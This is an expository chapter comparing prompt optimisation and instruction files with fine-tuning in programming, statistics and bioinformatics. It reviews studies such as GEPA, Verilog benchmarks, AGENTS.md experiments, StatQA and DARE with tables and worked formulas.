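Some abilities may be hard to convey in instructions. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA improved Qwen3-8B's tic-tac-toe, but the model still fell well short of one of the reference players. It also became more predictable. Against one opponent, it played only 6 different games out of 200, down from 96 before. The study concludes that further improvement requires changing the weights. That may be right, but a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would work.

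### Changing the prompt and the weights together

The last two rows of Tiwari and colleagues' table show that timing matters when combining GEPA with weight training. Running GEPA once before training the weights gave no lasting benefit, because the training eventually taught the model whatever was in the prompt. A larger GEPA budget before training did not help either.

The alternating method trains the model with a set of prompts that GEPA revises every six training steps, so the prompts keep up with the changing model. It was tested on an artificial task of finding a path through a network, at which the model almost never succeeded at first. Ordinary reinforcement learning made hardly any progress for about 250 steps. The alternating method began to improve after about 50 because GEPA could learn from written comments on the failures and produce the first few successes for the training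 to build on.

Alternation matched reinforcement learning's best score with 16% to 51% fewer rollouts, counting GEPA's own. The resulting prompt and weights work as a pair. On HoVer-hard, the final model scored 21.2% with its own prompt (in a slightly different test from the one in the table) and 17.9% with a prompt developed for the original model.

The prompt and the weights both contributed to the gain on HoVer-hard, but in mathematics almost all of the gain came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues partly attributed this to their starting model for mathematics, which was weaker at following instructions.

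### When prompt search finds nothing to improve

Other teams have had mixed results with GEPA. *PrefPO* (2026) introduces a rival optimiser that led on four of nine tasks, while MIPROv2 led on three and GEPA on two. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes a single agent that keeps editing one prompt and was competitive with GEPA while using 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts. However, in one case the agent added a bad instruction that stayed in every later version, whereas GEPA could have gone back to another candidate.

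*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA and SkillOpt on two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt improves a skill file, much as Skill∞ does. A second model reads the results of each batch of attempts and proposes up to four additions, deletions or replacements. The software keeps the edited file only if it scores higher on a separate set of selection questions.

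Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes for both methods, so the finished prompts could contain a stronger model's knowledge. The table gives scores on test questions that neither method had used:

| Test and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Prompt written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
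| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt. With Qwen, GEPA found no improvement and returned its starting prompt. This does not directly contradict GEPA's 20-point gain on HotpotQA in the original study, where the system had to search for documents and the prompt included instructions for searching. Here the models only had to read the relevant paragraphs they were given, which both already did well.

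GEPA's gains on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were statistically significant for both models. Giummarra and colleagues examined the 18 problems that DeepSeek got right only with GEPA's prompt. In 12, the model had originally run out of space before giving an answer. In the other 6, its original answer was correct, but the scoring program rejected its form, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected a mathematical error. Fixing missing answers helps users, but it doesn't mean the model has learned any mathematics from the prompt.

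### How one edit overfitted 100 questions

SkillOpt lost 6.2 points with DeepSeek on HotpotQA, which shows how a search can accept an edit that raised the score only by chance. It tried 20 edits on the same 100 selection questions and accepted one, which raised the average score by 0.8 points. The edit added an instruction to include qualifying phrases, so that the model would answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211".

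HotpotQA's scores measure how well the words of an answer match a reference answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The scoring program ignores "the", so the longer answer has four words. If the reference is just "8,211", the longer answer has P = 1/4 and R = 1, so its F1 is 0.4, while the short answer scores 1. If the reference includes the census, the two scores are reversed.

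Each such question's score therefore rises or falls by 0.6, which moves the average over 100 questions by 0.6 points. One or two extra questions with long reference answers could explain the 0.8-point gain. On the 500 test questions, the model's longer answers lost more points than they gained, though other parts of the skill may have contributed to the loss.

Trying many edits makes such accidents more likely. If none of k edits is truly better, the best of them will still appear to be better by roughly

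(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of selection questions and σ is the standard deviation of the change in score from question to question. Here σ was 0.323, so the formula gives (0.323 / √100) × √(2 ln 20) ≈ 0.079, or about 8 points. This is a rough guide, since it treats the edits as independent of one another, but a gain of 0.8 points is clearly no evidence of improvement.

Qwen's HotpotQA run is harder to explain by chance. One edit raised the selection score from 62.0% to 77.6%, but the test score fell from 82.2% to 78.9%. The starting selection score is surprisingly low for a model that scored 82.2% on the test with a one-line prompt. The edit may have fixed a problem that occurred only in the selection runs.

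A team can detect both kinds of failure by keeping some questions out of the search entirely, as the Medprompt team did. A larger selection set can help prevent them, but with the same σ and 20 edits, a team would need more than 6,000 labelled questions to bring the expected error down to one point. A team with that many could also consider fine-tuning.

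## How far does prompting go in programming?

Programming is a good field for comparing prompting with training because test suites can check programs automatically. Code is plentiful in public training data, which may be why written skills added relatively little to software engineering in SkillsBench. Prompts should help more where public code is scarce or a project has its own rules.

### From code models to general models

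In 2021, OpenAI trained a GPT model further on public code and called it Codex, a name it now uses for its coding harness. Other developers released separate code models, such as Meta's Code Llama. Since then, developers have trained their general-purpose models heavily on programming.

Some companies still train specialist models. Cognition builds them for software engineering, and SWE-2 appears to be its latest. On the company's own benchmark of changes to real software projects, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), SWE-2 scored 23.9%, well below the general-purpose Claude Opus 5.5 (45.5%) and GPT-6 Astra (42.8%). On the previous version, which had smaller tasks, the scores were much closer, at 50.0% for SWE-2, 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

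Cognition had no obvious reason to favour its rivals' models, which makes the gap more credible. But the models may differ greatly in size and cost, so the comparison does not show that specialisation failed. The result also can't be credited to prompting alone, because the general-purpose models were trained extensively on programming.

### Prompting against fine-tuning in Verilog

A fairer comparison is between improving a model's prompt and training the same model further. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The parts of a circuit all operate at once instead of following a sequence of steps. Public Verilog is scarce because most hardware designs are trade secrets.

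They tested 18 models on two benchmarks. VerilogEval simulates each circuit on a fixed set of inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference design. VeriThoughts uses formal methods to check that the circuit matches the reference for every possible input.

Each model received five kinds of prompt:

- the benchmark's plain prompt;
- a structured prompt with set fields for the input and output;
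- the structured prompt with a chain of thought;
- a two-stage prompt in which the model rewrites the specification before it writes the code;
- the two-stage prompt with a chain of thought.

With and without three solved examples, this made ten versions. The models made 20 attempts at each task with each version. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

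pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@10 of 76%. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten circuits works.

Four of the models were fine-tuned for Verilog. The two VeriReason models come from Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model. The two VeriThoughts models, which share their name with the benchmark, seem to come from the general-purpose Qwen2.5. The table compares each fine-tuned model, using the plain prompt, with its base model:

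| Benchmark and fine-tuned model | Base, plain prompt (pass@1) | Base, best prompt (pass@1) | Fine-tuned (pass@1) | Base, best prompt (pass@10) | Fine-tuned (pass@10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriThoughts: VeriThoughts-7B | 41.1% | 48.8% | 76.4% | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| VeriThoughts: VeriThoughts-14B | 57.9% | 69.1% | 74.9% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| VeriThoughts: VeriReason-3B | 42.8% | 66.1% | 53.4% | 79.9% | 77.5% |
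| VeriThoughts: VeriReason-7B | 61.5% | 65.4% | 59.1% | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| VerilogEval: VeriThoughts-7B | 20.7% | 20.7% | 42.5% | 50.1% | 66.5% |
| VerilogEval: VeriThoughts-14B | 49.4% | 51.0% | 38.1% | 68.6% | 60.0% |
| VerilogEval: VeriReason-3B | 18.8% | 18.8% | 24.9% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| VerilogEval: VeriReason-7B | 31.4% | 36.9% | 34.4% | 58.5% | 57.8% |

On either measure, the base model with its best prompt beat the fine-tuned model in four of the eight comparisons and lost the other four. Fine-tuning helped the 7-billion-parameter VeriThoughts model most, more than doubling the base model's pass@1 on VerilogEval, where no prompt improved on the plain one. The 14-billion-parameter version scored only slightly higher than its base model on its own benchmark, and lower on VerilogEval.

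The comparison is biased towards prompting in two ways. Collini and colleagues picked the best of ten prompts after seeing the test scores, and they gave the fine-tuned models only the plain prompt. The plain prompt hid part of the gain from fine-tuning. When both sides use their best prompts, the VeriReason models beat their base models on pass@10 in all four comparisons. VeriReason-3B, for example, reaches 92.4% on the VeriThoughts benchmark, against 79.9% for its base model. On pass@1, the fine-tuned and base models are within about a point of each other in three of the four comparisons.

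### Prompts that break a fine-tuned model

The VeriThoughts models had very different results. A structured prompt with a chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-14B's pass@1 on the VeriThoughts benchmark from 57.9% to 60.4%, but lowered VeriThoughts-14B's from 74.9% to 17.9%. Collini and colleagues think that fine-tuning on one rigid format made these models worse at following other instructions. The same prompt helped both VeriReason models on that benchmark, so the researchers' conclusion that structured prompts and intermediate reasoning harm models fine-tuned for hardware is too general. However, asking for a rewritten specification lowered VeriReason-7B's pass@1 from 59.1% to 12.5%.

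A lower score does not always mean a worse circuit. The score of GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model, fell from 92.5% to 51.4% when it was asked to rewrite the specification, because it added a test program that broke the scoring. Once the researchers removed the extra code, its score was similar to its scores with other prompts. The VeriThoughts models may also have written some correct circuits in a form that the software could not use.

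Larger commercial models beat the fine-tuned Verilog models without fine-tuning or elaborate prompts. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.7% on VerilogEval at the first attempt with the plain prompt, more than twice the 42.5% of the best fine-tuned model. Prompting still helped in some cases, such as when a structured prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on VeriThoughts from 87.0% to 95.5%.

Collini and colleagues call fine-tuning indispensable for production-quality hardware code. Their evidence supports this mainly for companies that must keep their designs on their own machines and can run only small models. Even these companies may do better with a larger base model than with a fine-tuned one, as Qwen2.5-14B's results on VerilogEval show.

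### Instruction files for a software project

Most programmers who adapt an agent to their work do so by adding a text file to the project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. The file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, may describe the project's structure, test commands and coding conventions. The harness adds the file to the prompt at the start of every session. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

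Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of model and harness with and without these files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks agents to resolve real reported issues in popular Python projects, and 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written their own files. The table shows the success rates on the 138 tasks:

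| Model | No file | File written by the model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Developers' files raised the average by 2.4 points and model-written files lowered it by about 2, but neither change was statistically significant. The difference of about 4 points between the two kinds of file was significant (p = 0.038). Model-written files raised the cost of running the agents by 20–23%, and developers' files raised it by as much as 19%.

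The agents failed to benefit even though they followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, 2026) found the opposite effect on efficiency. When they ran Codex on 124 small changes from 10 repositories, developers' AGENTS.md files cut the median running time by 29% and the median output by 17%. They did not test whether the resulting code was correct, so some of the faster runs may have been less complete. They also chose only small tasks and only files that covered certain topics, which may explain part of the disagreement.

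A smaller experiment suggests how a context file can save time without improving the result. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) studied a compiler project whose file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner.

Across Khatri's three projects, the files made no clear difference to success. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without them and 55.6% with them, while Codex passed 58.8% and 56.9%. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had made engineering mistakes and did not seem to lack any facts about the project. In one case, the software should have renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote it to retry after a failure. With only 15 to 17 tasks, though, the experiment would have detected a 30-point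 effect only slightly more than half the time.

### What to put in the file

In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, an overview of the codebase did not help agents find the right files sooner. Removing the overview, the testing instructions or the advice on tools from model-written files made no significant difference to GPT-5.2's success, but removing the testing instructions cut the cost of running it by 16–21%. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that an agent could not learn from the project's other documentation.

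A guidance file may help more if its author learns from an agent's mistakes. Shepard and Albrecht (2026) automated this in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*. A model invents ten bugs for a project, uses the current file to propose a fix for each, judges the fixes and edits the file. It repeats this up to five times, and the file may not exceed 3,000 characters.

An open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks. Averaged over four trials, it solved 25.5% of them without a file, 28.3% with the starting file and 33.0% with the revised one. With the revised file, the model produced fixes that the testing software could run for 56.2% of tasks, up from 41.7% without guidance. The share of those fixes that were correct stayed at about 59%.

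Many of the additional successes were on problems whose description named one part of the software when the fault was in another. Almost half of the lines added to the files were procedures, such as reproducing an error before trying to fix it. Such guidance may have been more valuable in this experiment because the model could see only about 16,000 tokens at a time. Stronger agents may follow these procedures without being told.

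The form of a rule can also matter. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) took web-development skills that had already proved useful and removed different parts of them. Only the rules about what not to do reliably helped, while code examples and rules about what to do made no difference on average.

Agents follow some kinds of rules less readily than they use a recommended tool. In *TellOnce* (2026), agents given written rules based on users' earlier corrections still had violation rates of 49.8% to 84.7% on one benchmark, depending on the model. Software that checked the agents' work and intervened lowered these rates by 15 to 16 points. If a rule can be checked automatically, it is therefore useful to add a check alongside the prompt.

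### Rare languages and private libraries

Almost all of these tests used Python, which models know well from training. Documentation should matter more for a rare language or a company's private library. Some evidence on rare languages comes from Collini and colleagues, who also used the prompt optimiser GEPA to search for better Verilog prompts.

For Qwen2.5-14B, GEPA wrote a page of rules about the language. One rule covers a circuit's reset signal. If the reset should take effect only when the clock ticks, the code should begin with `always @(posedge clk)`. If it should take effect immediately, the code should begin with `always @(posedge clk or posedge reset)` so that it also reacts to the reset itself. The rules were sensible, but the prompt did no better than the structured prompt with a chain of thought.

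Collini and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the underlying ability to design hardware. The rules may also have added little because they are standard Verilog that the model already knew. A private library's manual, by contrast, contains names and behaviour that the model could not have learned in training.

Gloaguen and colleagues came closer to this situation when they deleted all other documentation from the projects. Model-written instruction files then improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The agents could still read the source code, which may explain the small gain.

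In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had an agent study a small Python library and write an AGENTS.md file about it. The same model then had to rebuild the library from that file alone, without access to the source code. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, including descriptions of functions and steps for rebuilding the library.

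GPT-5.4's rebuilt versions passed all of the library's original tests in 13% of cases, and those of the smaller Gemma 4 never did. GPT-5.4 had its highest rate of complete success when given rebuilding steps, while Gemma 4 had its highest rate of partial success when given descriptions of functions. These low scores show how much detail a written description can leave out, but a manual could still help a model use a library, which is much easier than rebuilding one.

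### Would a maintainer merge it?

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people responsible for a project. It may duplicate an existing function, break the project's conventions or be hard to maintain. In open-source projects, maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it.

Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure this standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the central question as whether a maintainer would merge the change. Experienced maintainers wrote the grading criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, these cover whether the change behaves correctly, avoids breaking other features, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions. The benchmark also runs the agent's code against tests the agent has not seen.

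Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails one of them scores zero. Other changes receive a weighted score across the criteria. The result is not the percentage of changes that a maintainer would accept. If half of an agent's changes failed a blocking criterion and the rest averaged 90%, its score would be 45%.

Version 2.0 sets a higher standard and has larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Opus 5.5 led Cognition's October 2026 results with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its own comparison. Even the leading general-purpose models earn only about half of the available marks on difficult professional work.

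Results are no better in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on companies' private code with tasks such as calculating taxes or correcting bills. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, a small sample of such work.

Specific Labs lists each model together with its harness because the score depends on both. Gloaguen and colleagues note that developers now train models to use their own harness's tools, which can substantially improve coding performance. FrontierCode scores depend on the model, the harness and the prompt, so a higher score does not necessarily reflect a better prompt. Measuring the prompt's contribution requires running the same model in the same harness with different instructions, as the AGENTS.md experiments did.

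<!-- Note for the editor: the brief asks for a primary comparison showing general models overtaking code models, and for a study of rare languages or private libraries with documentation in the prompt. The researcher found neither. The section uses the nearest evidence instead (SWE-2 on FrontierCode; GEPA's Verilog rules, Gloaguen's deleted documentation and Polandra's rebuilt libraries). The sentences on Codex and Code Llama are general knowledge, and the 49.1% for Fable 5.2 comes from the brief, because the researcher did not reach Anthropic's page. -->

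## How far does prompting go in statistics?

Statistical software will calculate a test whether or not the data meet its assumptions, so a faulty analysis usually runs without an error message, whereas a faulty program often crashes or fails its tests. A model with a statistics package can leave the calculation to the software, but it still has to choose a method that suits the data. A prompt can supply some of the expertise needed for that choice.

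### Comparing the spread of two samples

Suppose a manager wants to know whether waiting times vary more at one clinic than at another. The manager has records for 200 patients at each clinic, with standard deviations of 20 and 17 minutes. Most waits are short and a few are very long, so the data are far from normally distributed.

If the prompt only asks whether the spread differs, a model may well choose the F-test, a standard textbook method. The test divides one variance by the other, giving F = 20² / 17² ≈ 1.38. For normal data, the p-value would be about 0.02, and the manager would conclude that the clinics differ.

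That conclusion is unsafe for these data. In large samples, the standard error of ln F is roughly

√((κ − 1)/n₁ + (κ − 1)/n₂)

where κ, the kurtosis, reflects how often extreme values occur. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for an exponential one, a common model of waiting times. Here ln F is about 0.325. With κ = 3 the standard error is 0.141, so the result is 2.3 standard errors from zero. With κ = 9 it is only 1.15 standard errors away, and the p-value rises to about 0.25. If the two clinics had exactly the same spread, the F-test would still report a difference about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

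Now suppose the prompt also lists the conditions for each test. The F-test and Bartlett's test need normal data, while Levene's test does not. Levene's test compares how far the values in each group lie from that group's centre, which for skewed data is usually taken to be the median. With exponential waiting times and these standard deviations, it would typically give a p-value of about 0.15. If the prompt also says that the waits are skewed, the model can rule out the F-test by matching that note to the list. The list is of little use if the prompt doesn't describe the shape of the data and the model doesn't check it.

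### What written conditions did for GPT-4o

*Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of choice with a benchmark called StatQA. The model gets a question and a description of a table, including each column's name, data type and number of rows, and whether its values are normally distributed. It must pick the relevant columns and choose every applicable method from a list, without calculating anything.

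The scoring is strict. An answer counts only if the columns and the methods both match the key exactly:

accuracy = questions with exactly the right columns and methods / all questions

The answer key for a question about the spread of non-normal data lists both Levene's test and Mood's rank-based test. A model that names only Levene's test scores zero, although a real analysis needs only one suitable test.

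StatQA has 11,623 questions, and the models answered a representative sample of 1,163. The table gives the percentage correct:

| | All | Correlation | Contingency tables | Distributions | Variances | Descriptive statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no example | 44.2 | 62.5 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 31.6 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 49.4 | 69.1 | 26.6 | 30.9 | 34.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o, one example and written conditions | 64.8 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 59.3 | 46.3 | 89.2 |
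| LLaMA-3 8B, one example and written conditions | 36.1 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 29.2 | 16.0 | 83.0 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuned | 77.1 | 79.8 | 65.2 | 88.6 | 55.3 | 97.3 |
| Statistics postgraduates with references | 53.5 | 47.1 | 23.1 | 65.2 | 37.5 | 92.3 |

Adding the written conditions, which took up less than a page, raised GPT-4o's score by 15.5 points. Asking for a chain of thought changed it by less than a point.

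The largest gain was on contingency tables, which show whether two categories, such as smoking and lung cancer, are related. Some of that gain came from learning the answer key's conventions. The conditions assign the chi-square test to large samples and Fisher's exact test to small ones. Choosing Fisher's test for a large sample is marked wrong under the key, even though the test is still valid there, if slower to compute.

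GPT-4o did worse on correlation when it was given the conditions. Zhu, Du and colleagues found that it more often picked the wrong columns and confused types of task. The notes may also have misled it, since they describe Kendall's correlation as suitable for small samples, but it is a correct answer in the key for a table of 200 rows.

### The fine-tuned model and the postgraduates

Fine-tuning worked far better than prompting for LLaMA-3 8B. The model scored 36.1% with the best prompt and 77.1% after fine-tuning, well above GPT-4o's best score.

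However, the same software generated the training and test questions, using the same templates and the same rules for the right answer. The two sets came from different tables, and GPT-3.5 reworded the test questions, but the fine-tuned model could still learn rules that the prompt left vague. Its biggest lead over GPT-4o was on distributions, where the written conditions recommend one normality test for small samples and another for large ones but don't give the cutoff, which training examples could show. It is unclear how much of the model's skill would carry over to questions that somebody else had written.

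The human comparison is weaker still. Six postgraduates, only three of them in statistics, answered 117 questions, about 10% of the models' sample. Even if each answer were independent, a score of 53.5% on that many questions would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Without references, the statistics postgraduates scored just 23.3%, which suggests that the test measures agreement with an unusual marking scheme as well as statistical skill.

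### Applicability errors and task confusion

Zhu, Du and colleagues also classified the wrong answers. Invalid answers did not follow the required format. Others used the wrong column, such as students' grade averages in a question about their GRE scores. In task confusion, the model or person misjudged the kind of analysis needed, for example by choosing a correlation coefficient to relate patients' sex to their type of chest pain, when both are categories. In an applicability error, the method was of the right kind, but the data did not meet its conditions.

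When people made errors, they mostly mistook one type of statistical task for another, especially contingency tables and correlation. Apart from the weak LLaMA-2 models, most errors by the language models were applicability errors, in which the model chose a method whose conditions the data didn't meet. These errors remained common even when the prompt included the conditions.

In one StatQA case, the question was whether the variances of Pokémon characters' heights and weights differed. The prompt marked both columns as non-normal. The model chose all four variance tests and justified the F-test and Bartlett's test on the grounds that the variables were normally distributed. It apparently had the normality requirement right but the data wrong, so repeating the requirement would not have helped. A good statistician would also have objected that a variance in square metres cannot sensibly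 be compared with one in square kilograms, but StatQA's format does not allow that answer.

### Newer models and textbook statistics

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and later models have largely mastered textbook statistics. *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) tested models on 1,000 problems from undergraduate and graduate courses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.8%, GPT-5.4 87.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 87.2%.

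Scores were lower in *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026), which gave 15 models statistics examinations with a bare prompt. The models got between 55% and 78% of the 73 multiple-choice questions right, with GPT-5.4 at 74%. Some of the failures had little to do with statistics. Twenty-four of these questions required reading an image. On one examination, seven questions relied on results from an earlier question that the prompt did not include. The prompt needs to supply those results, because expertise can't replace them.

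Research-level proofs are still hard for general models. In StatEval, GPT-5.4 averaged 61.7% on theorems from recent journal articles. On a subset of 200 problems, its score rose from 68.0% to 76.0% with related proofs in the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues describe one of these problems, where the model's proof constructed a probability distribution but never showed that it met the conditions of the hypothesis. With reference proofs in the prompt, the model checked each condition. The new prompt also told the models to plan the proof first, so the retrieved proofs may not account for all of the improvement.

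Lu, Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on general mathematics and then on statistical proofs. This raised its score on the easiest research problems from 28.6% to 36.3%. Using a stronger general-purpose model made a much bigger difference, as GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% without any help.

### Choosing a method and then running it

A statistician also has to run the analysis and interpret the output. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 404 questions, including 91 from StatQA, on 18 topics. For 198 practical questions, the model had to call the right one of 35 functions, fill in its settings and draw a conclusion.

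GPT-5.1 scored 68.6% overall and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.3%. All nine models did worse on the practical questions than on the others. Both leading models date from 2025, and their developers have released much stronger ones since.

The scores also reflect how the team selected the questions. If two open models both answered a question correctly, the team altered it. They generally kept the new version only if at least one of the models then answered it incorrectly or an expert approved it. This guards against memorised answers but makes the test harder than ordinary statistics. The alterations can also introduce errors. One true-or-false item correctly stated that checking an experiment daily and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produces too many false positives. The altered version adds the condition that the real effect is not zero, but a false positive can occur only when there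 is no effect.

To find out why some models did worse than others, Zhu, Ding and colleagues examined 38 practical questions that Qwen2.5-72B got right and DeepSeek-V3 got wrong. In 19, DeepSeek-V3 called the wrong function or none. In 9, it misinterpreted a correct result, and in 10 it made errors of format or execution. They classed the first two groups as statistical errors and concluded that the gap between models is mainly in statistical ability.

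Their own results with other harnesses cast doubt on this. The table gives scores on the practical questions:

| Harness | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain (the standard setting) | 57.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen Agent | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| AutoGen | 68.2% | 80.3% |
| CrewAI | 76.3% | 85.4% |
| Smolagents | 52.5% | 74.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 trailed in the standard harness but led in the other four, and CrewAI raised its score by almost 32 points without further training. Many of its apparent statistical errors must therefore have come from how the harness ran the model. When a model chooses the wrong test, it is worth trying another harness before concluding that the model needs statistical training.

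### Looking up the right function

StatABench's kit has 35 functions, while the R programming language, which many statisticians use, has thousands of specialised packages. Models often get these packages' functions wrong or use a generic method instead. In *DARE*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system for 8,191 R functions. Each entry contains the function's documentation and a profile of the data the function needs, such as whether the data should be normally distributed or sparse. For each task, the system adds the three best matches to the prompt.

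Prompting raised the average accuracy of ten models on 100 analysis tasks from 31.8% to 62.2%. Every model improved, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. In biostatistics and epidemiology, average accuracy rose from 30.8% to 74.6%. Grok 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 72%. The agents also took fewer steps, which cut the average cost by 37%.

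Sun and colleagues kept the ten models' weights fixed, but they fine-tuned a small model inside the retrieval system on more than 200,000 queries. After that training, the small model ranked the right function first for 88% of test queries, up from 44%. Prompting therefore succeeded here, but its success depended on specialised training elsewhere in the system.

The tasks also suit the method unusually well. Sun and colleagues made them from example scripts for functions in their own collection, so the retrieved documentation can nearly contain the solution. One task asks for a score of how strongly a stretch of DNA regulates gene activity. Without documentation, the agent calculated a simple ratio and reported −0.348, but with it, the agent used the specialised function and got the correct −0.2185. However, the documentation included an example that used the same 2,000 rows and the same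 filter settings. Both the example and the agent set the minimum RNA count to 0, although the request had not mentioned this setting and the default is 10. Documentation would probably help less with a problem for which nobody has written a matching example.

### Errors that remain

With documentation, 378 of the 1,000 runs still gave a wrong answer:

| What went wrong | Without documentation | With documentation |
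|---|---|---|
| Never finished | 173 | 35 |
| Wrong numerical or statistical result | 358 | 209 |
| Wrong count, shape or selection | 113 | 113 |
| Requested result left out | 19 | 13 |
| Wrong category or identifier | 14 | 5 |
| Wrong method, target or extraction | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 682 | 378 |

Documentation helped most when the agent would otherwise have overlooked a suitable function or called it incorrectly. Errors in passing settings to R functions fell from 38 to 13, and far fewer runs used up their 20 steps. In all, 333 wrong runs became right, though another 29 must have gone from right to wrong.

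The number of wrong counts and selections did not change. Documentation could still have fixed a few of these errors, because some runs that had previously never finished may now have ended in new ones. The language models also still had trouble setting up the analysis. In one task, all ten had the documentation for the correct function but chose the wrong settings, so they reported results from a different model configuration than the one requested.

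Choosing what to look for is harder still when the request does not name an analysis. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) planted patterns in public data tables and asked six newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find them using Python. The models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about faulty data, such as which column marks the corrupted rows, but only 41.9% of questions about how the variables affected an outcome, such as which variable's effect rose to a peak and then fell.

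In a second test, the models also received summaries of the table and fitted curves showing each variable's effect. Their score on those harder questions rose to 68.0%. The summaries and curves contained only information derived from the table the models already had, but someone else had chosen and run the analyses. GPT-5.6 Sol, already the best at 71.9%, gained only 6 points, so stronger models may need less of this help.

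The models also did better when questions were worded technically. Without the extra material, they answered 51.0% of the harder questions correctly in technical language, which often named the pattern to look for, and 32.8% when the same questions described a business concern. Technical wording can therefore get considerably better results from the same model, but users who need the model to tell them which analysis to use can't write such a prompt.

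## How far does prompting go in bioinformatics?

Bioinformaticians face the same statistical choices, but only after many computing steps. A sequencing machine reads DNA or RNA in short fragments, called reads, and writes millions of them to a file. In a study of which genes respond to a drug, an analyst removes unreliable reads, matches the rest to genes in a reference genome and counts the reads for each gene. The analyst then uses a statistical test to compare the counts in treated and untreated cells, and corrects for the number of genes tested. Without that correction, with 20,000 genes and a p-value threshold of 0.05, about 1,000 would seem to respond even if the drug did nothing. Finally, the analyst looks for what the responding genes have in common, such as a role in the immune system. This series of steps is called a pipeline, and each step has its own programs, file formats and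 settings.

Bioinformatics requires writing and running code, and knowing or looking up facts, such as which chromosome carries a gene. It also involves predicting what a sequence does, a different problem for which researchers have trained separate models on DNA, protein or cell data. Most of the evidence on prompting concerns code and facts.

### A fine-tuned code model against GPT-4

*BioCoder* (Tang, Qian et al., 2024) tested models on functions from 28 bioinformatics software projects. Each model had to write a missing function from a description, often with some of the surrounding code. Testing software then ran the model's version and the original on the same random inputs and compared the results.

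They also fine-tuned StarCoder, an open code model with 15.5 billion weights, on bioinformatics code. The table shows how often each model got a Python function right at the first attempt:

| Model | Description only | With all the surrounding code | With only the code it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 4.7% | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| StarCoder, fine-tuned | 7.3% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.7% | 22.8% | 28.8% |
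| GPT-4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 38.4% |

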